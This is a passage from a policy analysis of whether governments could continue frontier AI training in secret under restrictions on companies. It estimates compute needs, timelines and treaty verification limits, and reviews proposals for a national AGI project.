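Whether leaders would want the model depends on why they restricted companies. If they thought frontier AI was too dangerous for anyone to build, they would have the same reason not to build it themselves. If they mainly distrusted private owners, or feared that a rival would cheat, they might well continue in secret. Koonin expects democracies to comply visibly and authoritarian states to treat compliance as optional. Barnett (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Closing Window* that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably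 also enforce the rules against others.

The chance of discovery depends mostly on the size of the site, as the previous section explained. A state's capacity is harder to judge, because restricting companies would change how many chips and people the state could get.

### What a restriction would give the state

A slow program could catch up if frontier training runs stopped growing. Nesov estimates that training the leading models of 2026 takes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. El Capitan would need about 680 days to perform that many operations at 8-bit precision. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would be 20 times bigger by the time El Capitan finished.

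The same is true of new construction. In the fast case described earlier, a government copy of Colossus 2 would open in 2029 with 7 to 15 per cent of the capacity of the largest commercial site. If the companies stopped expanding now, the copy would match the largest commercial site's capacity when it opened.

Companies could still make some progress under a cap on training compute by using better methods or letting their models work longer on each problem. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He concludes that governments would also have to restrict some research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months.

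A restriction would also free many of the companies' chips for other uses. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had access to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all three used half of these for research and development, as OpenAI did, a ban on that work would free more than 2 million. A tenth of those would be enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about 100 days. The companies would probably use some of the freed chips to serve more customers, but the firms that rent them computing capacity would have good reason to welcome the government as a customer.

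Recruitment would also become easier. A classified program would no longer have to compete with the labs for the few people who have run the largest training runs, and a fall in the labs' share prices would make government pay more attractive. But foreign researchers would still have trouble getting clearances, and anyone who supported the restriction might refuse to help the state get around it.

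A state that adapted an open-weight model would also stop falling further behind, and the gap of perhaps six to ten months could shrink as the state trained the model further.

### What a restriction would take away

The companies' customers and investors pay for most of the world's AI chips. The Pentagon's entire AI budget request would replace only about a twelfth of what the four largest hyperscalers spend on AI. With so few orders, chipmakers would have to charge much more per chip or develop new ones less often. Demand would fall less if companies could keep selling access to their existing models, because they would still need chips to run them.

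The state would also lose the developers it learns from. Moonshot could match Grok 4 with far less compute partly because it used methods and model outputs that others had already paid to produce. A classified program could do the same until it matched the best models companies had built before the restrictions. To go further, it would have to find its own improvements, with fewer researchers than the labs had and no outside results to check its ideas against.

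These losses would take longer to matter than the gains. A government could take over idle data centres within months, while existing chips would keep working for years after the flow of new ones slowed. A restriction could therefore help a state program catch up with the 2026 frontier but later make it much harder for the program to advance as fast as the companies had.

### A cap on companies only

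The simplest restriction would forbid companies to train models above a certain size. It would not restrict chips or governments. Lawmakers often exempt national security. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Under such a law, an agency could hire a lab as a contractor, rent the data centre the lab already used, and have the same people train the next model in secret. A lab that could no longer sell new models would have a strong incentive to accept the contract and to lobby for an exemption that allowed it.

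Half of Colossus 2 could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in less than three months, at 16-bit precision and 25 per cent utilisation. Contracts, clearances, experiments and post-training would take longer than the run. A reasonable guess for the whole project is six to twelve months, or possibly less if the lab had a half-finished model when the law took effect.

Strict security would add a lot of time. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, reports that several teams have looked into upgrading existing data centres to withstand the best foreign spies. They tentatively concluded that it can't be done, so the study recommends a new site with security built in from the start. In the fast case, the first part of such a site would open in November 2027, and a run of this size could finish there around June 2028, 18 months after the decision to build. Most governments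 would probably accept weaker protection at first if they thought a rival was ahead.

The government might create the restriction by taking the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that if the government used the Defense Production Act to claim most of the advanced chips, it could prevent all other frontier training runs without nationalising any companies. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

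If the United States alone restricted its companies, Chinese companies would carry on openly and could probably match today's best American models within a year. That, rather than a secret program, might be the main result. It would be a serious objection to a purely national restriction, but it is a different problem from work moving into classified programs.

### A cap that also counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much stricter. This draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of what Apertus used. Member states would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored data centres and track the production of new ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site.

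Companies and governments could both keep running existing models. Barnett notes that the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. A treaty could therefore do little to stop an intelligence agency from keeping the best model it already had, though it could do much more to stop the agency from training a better one.

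A state that wanted to cheat would need chips that inspectors didn't know about. The AI Futures Project has estimated what share of the world's compute China could hide. Applied to the world's stock at the end of 2025, that share comes to between 20,000 and 280,000 H100-equivalents. The larger amount could perform 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in about seven months, while the smaller would need more than eight years.

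Researchers disagree about how easily a state could build up such a reserve. Barnett thinks governments that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the most advanced chips as hard to stockpile. That is true while better chips arrive every year and make old ones uncompetitive. But if a treaty stopped the race, the chips in a secret reserve would become outdated more slowly, so a state would have more reason to stockpile if it expected the treaty to succeed.

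Military data centres are another weak point. Barnett warns that states may refuse to allow a count of the chips there or to show inspectors classified research. Even an honest government would then have trouble proving that it had no secret program. If a treaty exempted military sites completely, a government could move chips into them before the count, and the restriction would work much like one that covered only companies.

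The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. Barnett thinks leaders might accept something similar for AI if they feared a catastrophe, though not today. But none of the national security professionals Gladstone AI interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia in this area seriously.

#### How better methods would weaken the cap

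A small hidden cluster would become more useful if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less compute. Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the most that could well escape notice. In a year they could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventeenth of the estimate for the leading models of 2026. If better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor *a* each year, the number of months before a year-long run could match those models would be:

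12 × ln(17) / ln(*a*)

The wait would be 31 months with *a* = 3, the low end of Barnett's range, and about eight months with *a* = 60. The run would then take another year, so the state would have its model after roughly 20 to 43 months.

The faster figure is unlikely under a treaty, because much of the recent progress came from labs with thousands of researchers and huge numbers of chips for experiments. A secret team with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to choose between testing new methods and training its model. But it could use existing AI models to do some of the research. Barnett thinks limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could do most of this work.

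For this reason, Scher treats research as something to verify in its own right. He lists 28 ways to verify it and groups those aimed at secret projects separately from those for monitoring declared organisations and chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers.

Koonin doubts that any of this could work, because an AI program has no "unique observable footprint". His example is training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, which looks the same from outside as weather forecasting. Apertus is that size, and training it took a tiny fraction of the compute used for Grok 4. His objection is strong for models like Apertus but weak for today's frontier models, whose training needs sites that satellites can find. It would become stronger if small clusters could eventually train much more capable models.

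### Most plans for a government project rely on the companies

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reports that this was the first of 32 recommendations, and that the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking.

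The Commission's proposed "Manhattan Project" for AI would rely on private companies rather than a state laboratory. The government would fund leading AI companies and their suppliers through multiyear contracts, according to Rinko (2024), in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems*. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, report that the Commission called partnerships with the private sector key but gave no specific investment strategy. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. Two years after the recommendation, there is no public sign that Congress has created such a program.

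For a study of the practical side, Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces soldiers and data centre builders. It concluded that the Department of Energy would be the most suitable owner of a national project. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists it asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run one well from day to day. The study therefore recommends a partnership in which officials supervise security and the chain of command while the labs do the technical work.

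They also doubted that the government could pay for everything. In April 2025, when they wrote, the hyperscalers expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure that year, equal to almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. They proposed letting private investors keep earning returns from models that the project judged safe to sell. A restriction that banned such sales would remove that funding.

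#### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a government project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. "The Project", a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), predicts that some form of government AGI project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compared the labs' future relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect the government to seize the labs. He called his version of the project "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

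Some of his intermediate predictions have held up well. He expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached that rate by August 2026. He also expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the June 2026 executive order on testing new models lets developers give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

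But the scheme is voluntary, and Koonin notes that the order explicitly rules out using it to require licences. The labs have not merged, and the Pentagon spent much of the year removing Anthropic's models from its networks. At the end of October, Ackerman was still calling for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and a joint venture of existing labs could start quickly because it would not have to wait for new buildings. The "trillion-dollar cluster" he describes looks much less likely by 2028. It would cost about 21 times as much as a copy of Colossus 2, and even that copy would take more than two years to build and accredit in the fast case.

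#### Steering instead of replacing

The Cairo Review predicts that governments will steer the companies but leave them privately owned. The US government would first require more information about models and data centres, then attach conditions to training and release. Later it could set up classified development work inside the labs and decide who gets scarce chips and power.

A dispute in 2026 fits this forecast. The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. The Cairo Review concludes that officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvised the decision, and that the episode will strengthen the case for formal powers over releases.

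A government that steers the companies' work has less need to move it into a classified program, but could move it more easily. If it can already use the best models early, it has little reason to build its own while the companies are allowed to continue. If a law then stopped their commercial work, the government could expand any classified projects already inside the labs, which would have cleared staff, secure rooms and contracts in place.

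None of these plans would work as written without the companies. Banning labs from training frontier models for any customer, including the state, would therefore hinder the plans much more than only banning them from selling new models.

### Which states could do it, and how soon?

The table shows roughly how long the program would take to match the best models of late 2026, if the frontier stopped there and the state decided in December 2026 to continue. The times are based on a final training run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or less if the program can learn from existing models.

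| State | Cap on companies only | Cap that also counts chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6–12 months with a lab's staff and data centre, about 18 months or more with a new secure site | Under a year if military sites were exempt, otherwise several years |
| China | About a year, using its companies' staff and chips | From about a year to more than eight, depending on the chips it had hidden |
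| EU countries | 2–3 years, if they gave a whole gigafactory to the project | Many years, if at all |
| Gulf states | Depends on American chips and foreign staff | Very unlikely |

The United States could most credibly threaten to continue in secret, because it has most of the chips and the experienced people. China could follow quickly by directing its companies, though its limited chip supply would hold back a secret program too.

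The European estimate assumes that the first gigafactories open on time in mid-2028. One site with about 155,000 H100-equivalents would then need six to thirteen months for the final run, depending on numerical precision. Seven sites with private investors and many users would be hard to turn into a secret program. Britain has a stronger claim to expertise because Google DeepMind is based in London, but even the public computers Britain plans for 2030 would have less capacity than one gigafactory. In the Gulf, Humain and G42 could each complete a run of this size in under two years with the chips they have permission to buy, unless the US government stopped the deliveries.
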